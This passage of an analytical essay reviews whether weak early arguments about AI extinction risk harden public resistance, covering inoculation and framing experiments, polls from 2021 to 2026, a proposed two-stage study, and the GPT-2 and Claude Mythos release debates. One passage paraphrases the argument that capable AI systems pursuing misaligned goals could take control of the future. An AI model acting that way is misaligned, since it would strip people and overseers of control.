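The experiments followed people for a month, or a few months at most, while the people who worried about the alarm of 2023 imagined a gap of at least five years. The existing data can't show how much resistance would remain after that long. The written treatment, for example, had an advantage of 0.38 at eight days and 0.28 at 29. If the advantage kept falling at that rate, halving every 47 days, practically nothing (0.002) would remain after a year. But many memories fade more slowly the older they are. If the advantage instead dropped by the same proportion every time the delay doubled, it would still be 0.15 after a year and 0.10 after five. Both curves fit the two measurements, and the one at 29 days is itself uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.47.

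Even the slower curve leaves only a small effect. At *d* = 0.10, about 54 per cent of the people who had heard the rebuttal would score above the average of those who had not. The slower curve is also optimistic about lasting resistance, because it starts from the treatment that lasted best in its original form, and part of that treatment's effect was direct persuasion. A person who hears one rebuttal of one argument about AI, and never thinks of it again, will probably be about as open to a good argument five years later as anyone else.

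Most people who remember a rebuttal for years will have encountered it more than once. The experiments with boosters and repeated tests suggest why, since each repetition gives people another chance to learn the answer. A newspaper that repeats the rebuttal, an opponent who uses it in a debate or a listener who retells it as an anecdote can serve as a booster. How often this happens with AI depends on who keeps repeating the answers. Caring about a subject doesn't ensure that people think about it often. In the climate experiment, participants rated the importance of climate change at 6.27 out of 7 on average, but how often they thought about it at only 3.95. AI risk is less familiar to most people, and they have even less reason to go over an old argument about it.

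Conversation is a likely form of rehearsal, and inoculation seems to encourage it. In 2009 Compton and Michael Pfau proposed that people might talk about an issue after an inoculating message because they are shaken and want reassurance from somebody they trust, or because they feel well prepared and want to defend their view. In 2012 Bobi Ivanov and colleagues reported that inoculated people talked about the issue more than uninoculated people, and that those who talked more were more resistant. The second finding is weaker evidence because the researchers could not assign people to talk with their friends. People who already cared about the issue may have both talked more and resisted better.

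Conversation could also spread resistance by carrying a rebuttal to people who never heard the original argument. For example, a colleague might tell a minister, in one sentence, that experts once predicted an AI disaster and why they were wrong. She then hears the argument and its refutation together, from someone she trusts. It is unclear how much resistance these second-hand versions produce, and they may lose detail with each retelling. But someone who wants to dismiss the subject needs little detail, and a short rebuttal is easier to remember than a well-argued one.

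## Weak arguments and backlash in political experiments

Most inoculation experiments exposed people to one attack on one belief. In politics, people hear arguments from both sides, in no particular order and often more than once. Political scientists study this mainly with framing experiments, which also provide the best evidence on whether a weak argument can turn people against the position it supports.

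### Strong and weak frames

A frame presents an issue in a way that emphasizes one consideration. In an example from Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), opposition to the estate tax rises when people hear it described as double taxation. Sniderman and Theriault (2004) discussed a larger effect, from question openings that told people nothing they didn't already know. About 85 per cent of people would let a hate group hold a rally if the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, but only 45 per cent would if it began by mentioning the risk of violence.

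To compare strong and weak frames, researchers usually ask a separate group of people, similar to the participants in the main experiment, to rate how effective each frame is. They then call the highly rated frames strong and the poorly rated ones weak. Strength in this sense means appeal to an audience, regardless of whether the frame is sound or misleading.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman used this method in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They tested adults and college students on two issues, a plan to limit urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The strong frames on urban growth were that limits would protect open space and that they would make housing more expensive. The weak frames were that limits would foster a sense of community and that voters lacked the competence to decide the issue. Some participants read one frame, and others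 read several on the same side or on opposing sides.

Strong frames moved opinion, while weak ones had little effect on their own, even when repeated. Chong and Druckman concluded that a frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it. Two opposing strong frames roughly cancelled out, but when a strong frame opposed a weak one, opinion moved in the strong frame's direction.

Chong and Druckman also reported a contrast effect. In some pairings, a strong frame shifted opinion more when it appeared with a weak opposing frame than when it appeared alone. They attribute this to people comparing the two frames and counting the weak one against its side. If they are right, viewers who watch a clumsy advocate of AI safety debate a competent sceptic on television could end up less concerned than viewers who watch an interview with the sceptic alone.

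The contrast effect is the clearest sign in this research of a weak argument harming its own cause, but it isn't inoculation. It changes what people think at that moment, and Chong and Druckman didn't test whether people who had seen the mismatched pair were harder to persuade with a good frame later. The effect also required a strong opposing frame. People who saw only the weak frame mostly kept their original views, like the students in the experiment by Petty and colleagues who heard weak arguments for a compulsory exam.

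### Messages weeks apart

Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) reports two experiments that varied the time between competing frames, one on the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001, and one on urban growth. The frames again neutralised each other when people received them together. When days or weeks passed between them, most people sided with the frame they had met most recently, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

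Some people held on to the first frame. Chong and Druckman attribute the difference to how people store opinions. Some judge a message as it arrives and keep a running verdict, which they can recall after forgetting the reasons for it. Others form an opinion only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind most easily, which tend to be from recent messages. In the Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman measured people's general tendency to evaluate things. In the urban growth experiment, they encouraged some students to evaluate each message as they read it and had others focus on something else. The people who evaluated as they went had more stable opinions and gave more weight to earlier messages.

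This divides the audience for AI risk in a way that should worry advocates more than the average result does. Most of the public probably doesn't keep a running opinion on AI catastrophe, so a poor argument heard in 2023 should count for little once they hear a better one. Officials who have to write recommendations and columnists who have to take a position are much more likely to have formed an opinion when they heard the argument and kept it, and their opinions matter most to policy.

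Timing also matters for someone replying to a frame. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman ran another experiment over time to test when a reply works and whether repeating it helps. They found that the best strategy depends on the audience. People who were motivated to form strong opinions from the first frame tended, under some conditions, to defend those opinions against the reply.

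In these experiments, the people who kept their view were defending one that the first message had persuaded them to adopt, whereas accidental inoculation starts with a message that failed to persuade. An attentive official who first hears a persuasive warning about AI should be harder to reassure later, while one who first hears a confident rebuttal of a warning should be harder to alarm.

### When people choose what to read

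Druckman and colleagues described the usual focus on a single moment as a limitation of framing research. They set out to fix a second limitation, that participants in most experiments read what the experimenter gives them. They studied opinions about health care policy over several sessions. Participants saw a frame favoring one side at the start and a frame favoring the other at the end. In between, some saw the first frame repeated, and others could choose which articles to read.

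People who chose what to read kept the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected the later one, about as firmly as people who had seen the first frame several times. The earlier rule that the latest message has the most influence therefore seems to hold mainly for people who hear nothing more about a subject in between, or who can't choose what they hear. Given a choice, people tended to look for articles that agreed with the view they had just formed, which gave them something like the booster treatments that Maertens and colleagues tested.

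That could explain how resistance to arguments about AI risk might survive for years when laboratory effects fade within weeks. The first impression doesn't have to last if it influences what a person reads next. An official who leaves an early briefing thinking that AI risk is silly may subscribe to a newsletter that mocks it, and two years later her view will rest on a hundred articles. But the early argument would be only partly to blame, because a persuasive one could have started the opposite habit. The experiment lasted weeks, so it shows that this process can start, but it doesn't show that the process continues for years.

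In a related experiment, reported in 2011, Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied how people form opinions about carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food. Adding facts to an argument made it little more persuasive. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they rated new facts more highly when those facts supported it. Few people had a view of nanotubes to begin with, which makes the case closer to AI risk than health care is. The findings suggest that the fourth premise, that an old answer works against a different and stronger argument, can hold without any rebuttal, because people who have made up their minds may not recognise the later argument as stronger.

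### Climate coverage and the sceptic's reply

Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested a sequence closer to ordinary news reading in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage on climate beliefs and attitudes* (2022). They randomly assigned Americans to different articles about climate change across four survey rounds, and 2,898 people completed the last round. Some articles reported climate science, some were opinion pieces by sceptics, and some covered the issue as a fight between the parties.

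Science coverage immediately made people's beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action, even among Republicans and people who denied that humans cause climate change. These gains shrank over time, and sceptical opinion pieces shrank them further, but coverage of party conflict did not.

Here the latest message had the most influence, as it did for most people in the 2010 experiments. The good argument came first and the sceptical one weakened its effect, whereas the fear in the AI debate is that weak arguments will come first and undermine good ones. If concern stays low after a strong warning, that doesn't prove that earlier weak warnings had hardened the audience, since ordinary forgetting and a few sceptical columns can produce the same outcome.

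### How rare backlash is

The idea of backlash, in which a message pushes people the other way, became popular after Nyhan and Jason Reifler published an experiment in 2010. In it, conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion were more convinced of the claim than conservatives who did not read the correction.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter looked for backfire on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues chosen because they divide Americans along party lines. People read corrections of misleading statements, and the corrections did not trigger backfire on any of the issues. Nyhan himself concluded in 2021 that researchers and journalists had exaggerated the effect. In his view, misperceptions persist mostly because the effects of corrections fade and politicians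 and the media keep repeating the false claims.

Corrections concern facts, whereas advocates of AI safety mostly want to change attitudes. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, reports three large survey experiments on attitudes to gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. The death penalty topic came from a 1979 study in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students a mixture of research for and against it. When asked how their views had changed, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed, but people are poor judges of how much a text has changed their minds. Guess and Coppock instead compared randomly assigned groups who had read different evidence, and found no backlash, even among the people most likely to resent the message.

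Coppock extended the argument in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), where he argues that persuasive information moves people on both sides of an issue slightly in its direction and by similar amounts, so their opinions stay as far apart as before. He and two colleagues had earlier tested newspaper opinion pieces on the general public and on a sample of people in influential jobs, such as journalists and congressional staff. Both groups moved towards the writers' positions, although insiders are commonly assumed to be immune to such articles, and some of the movement remained a month later.

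The strongest contrary evidence comes from a 2018 study in which Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow, for a month, an automated account that reposted messages from prominent figures on the other side of politics. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, but that change could be due to chance. A month of messages from disliked politicians involves more exposure, and more partisan material, than a single article, and Bail's participants could see who was speaking. Messages about AI risk could become similarly partisan if one party adopted the cause. The 2017 paper's warning about polarising advocacy concerned something like this.

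The finding that backlash is rare applies mainly to decent arguments, so it offers advocates only limited reassurance. Experimenters mostly choose messages that they expect to work. Wood and Porter used official statistics, and Coppock's opinion writers were professionals. The weak evidence effect would count as backlash in these experiments, but few of them included an argument poor enough to produce it.

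These experiments all compare group averages. Nobody can observe how the same person would have answered without reading the message, so an average gain of 0.1 points could mean that every reader moved up a little, or that many moved up and a few moved down. Guess and Coppock sensibly looked for backlash in the subgroups where theory predicts it, but this approach would miss a small minority scattered across all the subgroups. Such a minority could matter for AI policy if it included someone influential, such as a committee chair.

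### Resistance without backlash

Proof that messages never push anyone's opinion in the opposite direction would not rule out inoculation, because resistance shows only in how people respond to the next message. To detect this resistance, researchers have to vary the early and later messages independently. The table shows invented averages for four groups on a seven-point scale of concern about AI.

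| | No later case | Strong later case | Effect of the later case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early case | 3.0 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| Weak early case, with a rebuttal | 3.1 | 3.4 | +0.3 |

A researcher who compared only the groups in the left-hand column would find that the early case raised concern by 0.1 points, and would correctly report no backlash. The damage appears only in the right-hand column, where the early case halved the effect of the strong one. Wood and Porter, Guess and Coppock, and Bail and colleagues all tested whether a message moved people the wrong way, but none tested whether it made a later, stronger message on the same side less effective.

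Even if the early case halved the later one's effect, that wouldn't prove inoculation. The early case may have already given people a reason that the later one repeats, leaving the later one less to add. Somebody who already knows that developers can't fully inspect what a system has learned will not be moved by hearing it again. To separate this from resistance, researchers would need an early case that shares no reasons with the later one. They would also need one group that reads the weak case without the rebuttal and another that reads only the rebuttal, since a confident article dismissing AI risk might produce the whole effect by itself. They would then have to wait, ideally for months, before presenting a later case that a separate group had rated as much stronger than the early one.

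Such experiments are scarce in large part because they need many participants. When *N* people are divided evenly into two groups, the estimated difference between the groups has a variance of 4σ²/*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. A reduction in persuasion is a difference between two such differences, and estimating it from the same *N* people in four equal groups gives a variance of 16σ²/*N*. Detecting the reduction therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an ordinary effect of the same size. It usually takes even more, because the reduction is usually smaller than the effect it reduces.

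If a strong later case moves opinion by *d* = 0.2, a respectable effect for a political message, a two-group experiment needs about 780 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If an earlier rebuttal removes a third of that effect, in line with the replication by Fransen and colleagues, the reduction is only 0.067, and the four-group experiment needs about 28,000 people. Measuring everyone's opinion at the start lowers this to about 10,000 if the opening answers correlate at 0.8 with the final ones. But if half the participants drop out during the wait, as nearly half did over a month in the work by Maertens and colleagues, researchers have to recruit 20,000. The climate experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, large for the field, finished with fewer than 3,000.

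In 2017, Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans on the scientific consensus about climate change. Telling people about the consensus raised their estimate of it by about 20 percentage points, but showing them a misleading petition as well wiped out almost the whole gain. People who also read a detailed warning refuting the petition in advance kept about 13 points of the gain. This is good evidence that a refutation can protect a view on a contested issue where people hear both sides. Testing the fear about AI would require a group whose sceptical view was protected before they saw sound evidence against it, and the experiment had no such group.

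Advertising research provides another check. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The effects were small and differed little between early and late in the campaign. If each advertisement made viewers noticeably more resistant, later ones should have had less effect, because Americans had by then seen and argued with hundreds. The check is crude, because the advertisements changed from week to week and voters may already have reached their peak resistance by the spring.

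The same problem affects any experiment on AI risk run today. A control group that reads nothing during the experiment has still seen several years of headlines about extinction and columns mocking them. If those columns made people resistant, everyone in the experiment arrives resistant, including the control group. The researchers will see only that strong arguments persuade less than they had hoped, and they may blame the arguments. Asking people beforehand what they have heard would help a little, although people who remember the most headlines also tend to be those who cared most to begin with. A cleaner test would use a danger from AI that the press has not yet covered, so that the experimenters could supply both the weak first argument and the reply to it.

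## What has been measured about AI risk arguments and the public

An early argument for AI risk can inoculate only people who already dismiss the risk or who come to dismiss it while hearing the argument. Polls that repeat the same question give a rough idea of how many people dismiss it and whether that number grew after the alarm about AI in 2023. In a few experiments, researchers have shown people particular arguments about AI and recorded whether their views changed.

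### Opinion since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned or more excited. In December 2022, 38 per cent said more concerned, almost the same as a year earlier, when the wording was slightly different. By August 2023 the figure was 52 per cent, and it stayed between 50 and 52 per cent through June 2026. Over the same period the share who felt mainly excited fell from 15 to 9 per cent. The open letters appeared during the eight months in which concern rose, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time then, and the polls can't separate the two effects. Pew's question is about AI in general, so a person can answer "more concerned" and still think talk of extinction is ridiculous.

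The polling company YouGov has used the same wording in three surveys to ask how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. It asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023), shortly after the pause letter and eight weeks before the extinction statement, so that survey does not measure concern before the alarm began. It asked again that November (YouGov, 2023) and in a survey that ended on 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

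| Date | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Not very concerned | Not at all concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | 23% | 17% | 13% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | 24% | 23% | 11% |
| Spring 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | 22% | 16% | 18% |

Concern was nearly the same in the first and last rows, but it fell and recovered in between. It was 36 per cent in late 2024, according to a YouGov poll reported by MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent that June. The margin of error in these smaller polls is about four points, so the ten-point fall after April 2023 was real. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar dip. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026.

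People who worried about the 2023 alarm would have expected the fall, since the public got used to chatbots in those quiet years. The recovery is harder to reconcile with their scenario, because concern about extinction returned to roughly its 2023 level within a year and a half of its low point, and a public that had become resistant to the subject should have taken longer. But the recovery may have had little to do with extinction. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. In a poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 80 per cent were concerned about AI, and according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55 per cent expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since the previous April. YouGov's 2026 survey also asked about extinction only after people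 had rated their concern about deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs, which may have made them more worried.

### Who held a view to protect

In spring 2026, 38 per cent of Americans had little or no concern about extinction, including 16 per cent who had none at all. The 38 per cent is an upper estimate of the group whose dismissive view a rebuttal could protect. It includes some people who don't dismiss the danger, since someone who thinks extinction fairly likely but a century away might also tick "not very concerned". The 16 per cent are a better match for the dismissive listener in the inoculation account. Another 18 per cent were unsure, so they had no dismissive view to protect.

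The share of people with no concern at all grew from 17 to 23 per cent between April and November 2023, as one would expect if the alarm had put some people off. By 2026 it had shrunk again, while the share who were unsure had grown from 11 to 18 per cent. This suggests that many dismissive views were not firm, although YouGov interviewed different people each time and did not ask how certain they were. Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to have made people dismissive. In the poll from late 2024, 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 per cent overall.

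People who accept the danger may still not act on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Inoculation can't explain this, because these voters already believe the claim that inoculation is supposed to make people resist.

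### Unconvincing arguments on their own

The closest thing to a direct comparison of arguments for AI risk is an informal study by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate. Ten of the arguments were real, and the eleventh was a control. The researchers introduced the control as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

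In the main poll, 65 per cent of people kept their estimate of the danger, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. For the real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seventeen, so the arguments may have had very little effect in either direction. People's initial estimates were fairly high, with a mean of 24 per cent and a median of 11 per cent, so few of them thought there was no danger.

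The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It was that experts give human extinction a substantial chance, such as 5 per cent. Advocates often use this argument in public, and the 2023 extinction statement relied on a similar one. A reader of the study suggested that people moved towards the number they had just read. If so, a person whose estimate dropped from 11 per cent to 5 was agreeing with the experts rather than rejecting them, and that should not make her harder to persuade later.

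The study is too small to show whether any one argument pushed people away. About 45 people read each argument. If about a third of them change their estimates, as in the main poll, an argument would need to lower about eight more estimates than it raised for the difference to stand out from chance. The ratings of how compelling the arguments were don't help much either. Every argument averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. The music argument had the third-highest rating but ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut his estimate from 26 per cent to zero. Political scientists usually use such ratings to label frames weak or strong, but the ratings would be a risky way to choose a weak argument about AI.

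Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigners who want to mobilise the public, ran a larger comparison in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time, fifteen times, and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that advocates should lead with nearer harms. They also argue that reminders of death make people defensive, but the test could not show this, because when people have to choose between messages, one theme must come last even if all six raise concern.

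Testing whether a message repels people requires comparing those who saw it with those who did not. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. The experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets differed only in content.

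The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is roughly *d* = 0.25 if the standard deviation was about one point, as is common on such a scale. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the gain was 0.31, but it was no longer reliable after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. They found no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but this did not recur in the third. Headlines state a claim with almost no argument, so they are about as weak a version of the case for AI risk as most people will meet, yet on average they still made people take the danger more seriously.

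Longer texts can worsen people's general view of AI without clearly changing their minds about losing control of it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether human-like descriptions of AI affect readers, and found little sign that they do. To check that reading could change views at all, they gave 100 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and analysed the 97 who passed a comprehension test. They found strong evidence that these people came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but the results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive. This part of the study compared people's answers before and after reading and had no separate control group.

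None of these results shows that an unrebutted, unconvincing argument about AI turns people against its conclusion. That is consistent with the political experiments in which backlash was rare, but the evidence is limited. Only AI Impacts deliberately included arguments that its researchers considered weak, and its groups were the smallest.

### Arguments with a reply attached

Estimates fell in AI Impacts' first round, in which the researchers listed counterarguments beneath each argument, as they also do in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One of the ten arguments is that people will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to them. Participants in the first round read arguments like this one, followed by unanswered objections. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised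 them and twelve did not change them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in eighty times. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the effect of what people worried about inoculation describe, a case for AI risk with a rebuttal attached. It suggests that the rebuttal lowers concern and the argument alone does not. But the comparison is between separate rounds, the first with only 40 people, and something else that changed between rounds may have contributed. The estimates also fell immediately, before anyone had heard a second argument, so the result shows a direct loss of concern but not whether those 40 people became harder to persuade.

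A commenter on the study proposed adding an answer to each counterargument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an event where something similar happened. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered beforehand, and Soares could reply to each one. Of the 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, 33 per cent raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, 61 per cent did not change it and 7 per cent lowered it. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

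The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own speech, and some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. Even so, concern rose despite objections that the speaker answered, whereas unanswered objections in the AI Impacts poll were associated with a fall in concern. People also became surer of their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, including some whose estimates had not changed. Most of this audience was already worried, so if the event made anyone harder to persuade, it probably made them more resistant to reassurance.

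The Harvard survey also offers limited evidence on how people respond to a second message. Kestin and Soares asked how much each person had already heard about the arguments. Among those who had heard a little, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among those who had heard a great deal, 22 per cent raised them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them, though with so few people this could easily be chance.

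Inoculation would produce this pattern, but so would familiarity with the arguments. The starting estimates favour familiarity, because before the talk, people who had heard more were about as worried as people who had heard less. What they had already heard had not made them dismissive. But the survey would miss anyone whom an early argument had put off, since few such people would come to an evening talk on the subject.

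### A two-stage experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people are given a weak argument for AI risk and then, after a delay, a stronger one. All participants in the studies above gave their last answers in the same session as the message or on the same evening.

Such an experiment could randomly assign people to four groups, each of which would read something different at the start. About six months later, all four groups would read the same strong case. Everyone would rate their concern immediately before and after reading it, so that researchers could measure how much each person's concern changed.

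| Group | What it reads first | What the comparison with the first group tests |
|---|---|---|
| No early message | An article on another subject | – |
| Weak argument | A poor argument for AI risk | Whether a poor argument does harm if nobody answers it |
| Weak argument with rebuttal | The same argument and a confident reply | Accidental inoculation |
| Strong argument | A good argument for AI risk | How much of any loss comes from having heard a good case before |

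Inoculation is the most likely explanation if the strong case persuades people who read the rebuttal less than it persuades the first group, but persuades people who read a strong argument first at least as much. Researchers should test the strong case on a separate sample beforehand to confirm that it changes people's views, because ratings of how compelling it seems are a poor guide.

The number of people needed depends on how large a loss the researchers want to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, a study needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*², or 15.7 / *d*², people in each. Measuring each person's gain multiplies this by 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, if answers just before and just after the later case again correlate at 0.8. Making three comparisons with the first group requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the numbers by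 about a third. The last row allows for half the participants not returning.

| | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Per group, with one answer after the later case | 390 | 1,570 |
| Per group, with each person's gain | 160 | 630 |
| Per group, after allowing for three comparisons | 210 | 840 |
| All four groups | 840 | 3,350 |
| People to recruit if half drop out | 1,700 | 6,700 |

If the later case moves opinion by *d* = 0.2 without the early argument, a loss of 0.2 would mean that the early argument had eliminated the effect, and a loss of 0.1 would mean that it had halved the effect. Detecting a loss of a third, or 0.067, would take about 15,000 recruits. The earlier figure of 28,000 was higher because half the people in that design never read the later case, and nobody gave their opinion just before it.

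These totals assume that the researchers take anyone who volunteers. If inoculation protects only people who already dismiss the danger, the researchers would need to recruit from that group. By YouGov's figures, only 16 per cent of Americans are not concerned at all, so finding 6,700 of them would mean screening about 42,000 people, or about 18,000 if people who are "not very concerned" also count. YouGov questioned nearly 21,000 people in one day in 2023, so pollsters could do this screening in a national survey. There are too few legislators for an experiment of this size.

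A cheaper partial test may be possible with people who have already seen the first message. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned their participants in 2024 and tracked them well enough to prevent anyone from taking part twice. Researchers could invite them back and show them all a strong new argument about AI risk. If the four groups were equal in size, about 2,700 people read the extinction headlines and as many read nothing. If a third of each group returned, the experiment could detect a difference in gains of about *d* = 0.08 after more than two years. It would show whether poor coverage of the danger had made people harder to persuade, but not the effect of a rebuttal, because the 2024 headlines came without one.

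## Stock rebuttals and officials in the AI debate

Nobody has run the two-stage experiment, but the public AI debate is a rough version of it. Since 2019, developers and campaigners have made specific claims about dangerous AI, critics have answered them in print, and newer systems have given both sides more to argue about. If weak early arguments harden opposition, we would expect critics and officials to have reused their old answers against the new claims. A stock rebuttal is a short answer that circulates and gets reused in this way.

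Some stock rebuttals fit almost any argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three that recur in the popular media. The argument from human frailty is that the danger comes from people, not AI. The checkpoints argument is that people will have many chances to step in before a catastrophe. The distraction argument is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and so draws attention away from the harms AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the investment, and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the alarm. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also count against the distraction argument, since reading about extinction did not consistently lower concern about present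 harms.

The distraction argument is about the effects of discussing the danger, not whether the danger is real. A laboratory could publish alarming test results every month without weakening the argument. An objection to a particular experiment is easier to overcome, because somebody can run a better one. Rebuttals about speakers and their motives should therefore outlast rebuttals about evidence, and they mostly have.

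### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a much smaller version. The company cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure (Shibuya 2022, *GPT-2*). It released larger versions in stages from May and the full model in November. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms never appeared, and by then people could get similar models elsewhere. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, argued at the time that holding the model back did little good because others could easily replicate the work, though she thought it might set a useful precedent.

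Huyen's objection was sound, but it applied to one model. People still repeat a looser version, that AI companies call their products dangerous to get attention. Journalists also turned OpenAI's remarks about malicious applications into the phrase "too dangerous to release", which is much easier to mock, and even sympathetic articles now attribute that phrase to the company.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix security flaws. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* pointed out that no major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous since GPT-2. About two months later, Anthropic added safeguards and put Mythos on general sale. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noted that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement later went to Anthropic,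 and accused them of running "literally the same play for seven years". In his account, they frighten people, enjoy the publicity and then release the product.

The evidence in the two cases was very different. OpenAI had guessed in 2019 that people might misuse a text generator. Anthropic reported that Mythos had written working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, on a test where its predecessor succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. It also reported that Mythos had found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, attributed the caution over GPT-2 to ignorance but thought that Anthropic knew exactly what its model could do.

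These were Anthropic's own figures, so a sceptic could reasonably doubt them. Marcus's *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* said that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* proposed discounting almost everything AI companies claim until outsiders have checked it. Outside testing can settle such objections, and some results soon arrived. By 1 May, according to ANI's *AI is changing cyber offense and defense*, the British government's AI Security Institute had announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyber-attacks from start to finish.

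The comparison with GPT-2 doesn't rebut any of this. The June release doesn't prove that Anthropic was bluffing in April either, because the company had said from the start that it would develop safeguards first and then make models of this class widely available. The comparison does give a reason to suspect the company's motives, and a listener who has seen one such announcement come to nothing can fairly ask for more evidence the second time. Marcus went further. His first point against the warning was that the world had not ended, but Anthropic had warned about software flaws.

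Other writers, including The Decoder's, recalled GPT-2 to say that this time was different. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* opens with the 2019 episode but concludes that the new warnings "should not be dismissed". Marcus himself, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, doubted the company's account but still concluded that governments must oversee what developers release. So the old rebuttal can make someone distrust a company without making them oppose regulation.

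Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, had more reason than most to dismiss AI-generated security reports, because he and his colleagues had spent months receiving ones that were obviously wrong. He called them funny and not very worrying. Then the reports became good, and he told people that "the world switched". Despite the earlier bad reports, he recognised the good ones within about a month. But he could check each report against the code, while a senator listening to a warning about superintelligence has no comparable way to check it.

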